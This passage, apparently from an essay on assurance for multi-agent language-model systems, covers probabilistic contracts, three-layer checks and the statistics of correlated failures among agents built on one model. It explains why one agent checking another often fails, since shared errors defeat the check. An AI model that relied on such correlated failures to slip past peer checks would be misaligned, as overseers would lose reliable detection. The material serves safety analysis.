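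On three other tasks, with five training runs each, the teams succeeded in every final test. In timing trials, comparable methods took about 7 to 11 times as long to train. But Klukas and Neary assume, without proof, that waiting agents don't interfere with the one at work, and that only one step is in progress at a time. The parallel rule exists for the cases these assumptions exclude. Also, the success rates are estimates from trial runs, so they don't prove that an agent will do as well from its worst starting position.

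### Promises kept with some probability

Some promises, such as "leave alone anything that another person or agent may be using", can't be built into a tool. For these, a measured success rate may be the best evidence available. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue that contracts for language-model agents should come with probabilities. They divide the checks on one agent into three layers, which check whether the plan fits the user's intentions and the rules, whether the agent is certified for the present situation, and whether each movement is safe. If the layers succeed with probabilities p1, p2 and p3, all three succeed with probability at least p1 + p2 + p3 − 2, however their failures are related. For example, if each layer succeeds 99% of the time, all three succeed at least 97% of the time.

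The same reasoning gives much weaker results for large groups. Suppose 100 agents each keep a promise with probability 0.99. If their failures are independent, the probability that all of them keep it is 0.99^100, or about 0.37. If the failures are related, the probability can be very different.

| How the failures are related | Probability that all 100 keep the promise | Probability that two particular agents both fail |
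|---|---|---|
| Exactly one agent fails every time | 0 | 0 |
| Independent | 0.37 | 0.0001 |
| All fail together or none does | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The average number of agents that fail is one in every row. If a single breach is enough to do harm, independent failures are worse than failing together. But if one agent is supposed to catch another's mistakes, failing together is much worse, because both agents are 100 times as likely to fail as they would be with independent failures. A group that fails together also does far more damage when it fails, since everyone breaks the promise at once.

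Agents built on one model are unlikely to fail independently. They share weights, so an ambiguous clause or a malicious text that misleads one may mislead them all. Bensalem and colleagues warn that several layers of checks can fail together in this way when they rely on one model. They expect using different models to help only partly, because leading models learn from much of the same data.

The evidence for this comes mostly from question answering. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, while the typical correlation between human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more alike when models share a developer or base architecture, and when the models are more accurate. These studies measured errors rather than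 broken promises, but their results make it risky to assume that a second company's model will notice what the first one missed.

The 0.99 also depends on the other agents. If testers measured it while everyone else kept their promises, it no longer applies after the first breach. With independent failures, the probability of at least one breach among the 100 agents is 63%, and nobody has measured how the other agents behave afterwards. Bensalem and colleagues suggest contracts in which a small violation of an assumption weakens the guarantee only a little. This requires a measure of the violation's size, which exists for distances and speeds but not for the meaning of a plan. They leave groups of agents to future work.

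For all 100 agents to keep the promise with probability 0.99, each could fail only about once in 10,000 runs, if failures are independent. To support that rate with 95% confidence, testers would need about 30,000 independent runs without a failure, under the same conditions as the real work. They would have to repeat the tests whenever the model changed, unless the save command refused to write to B's two files.
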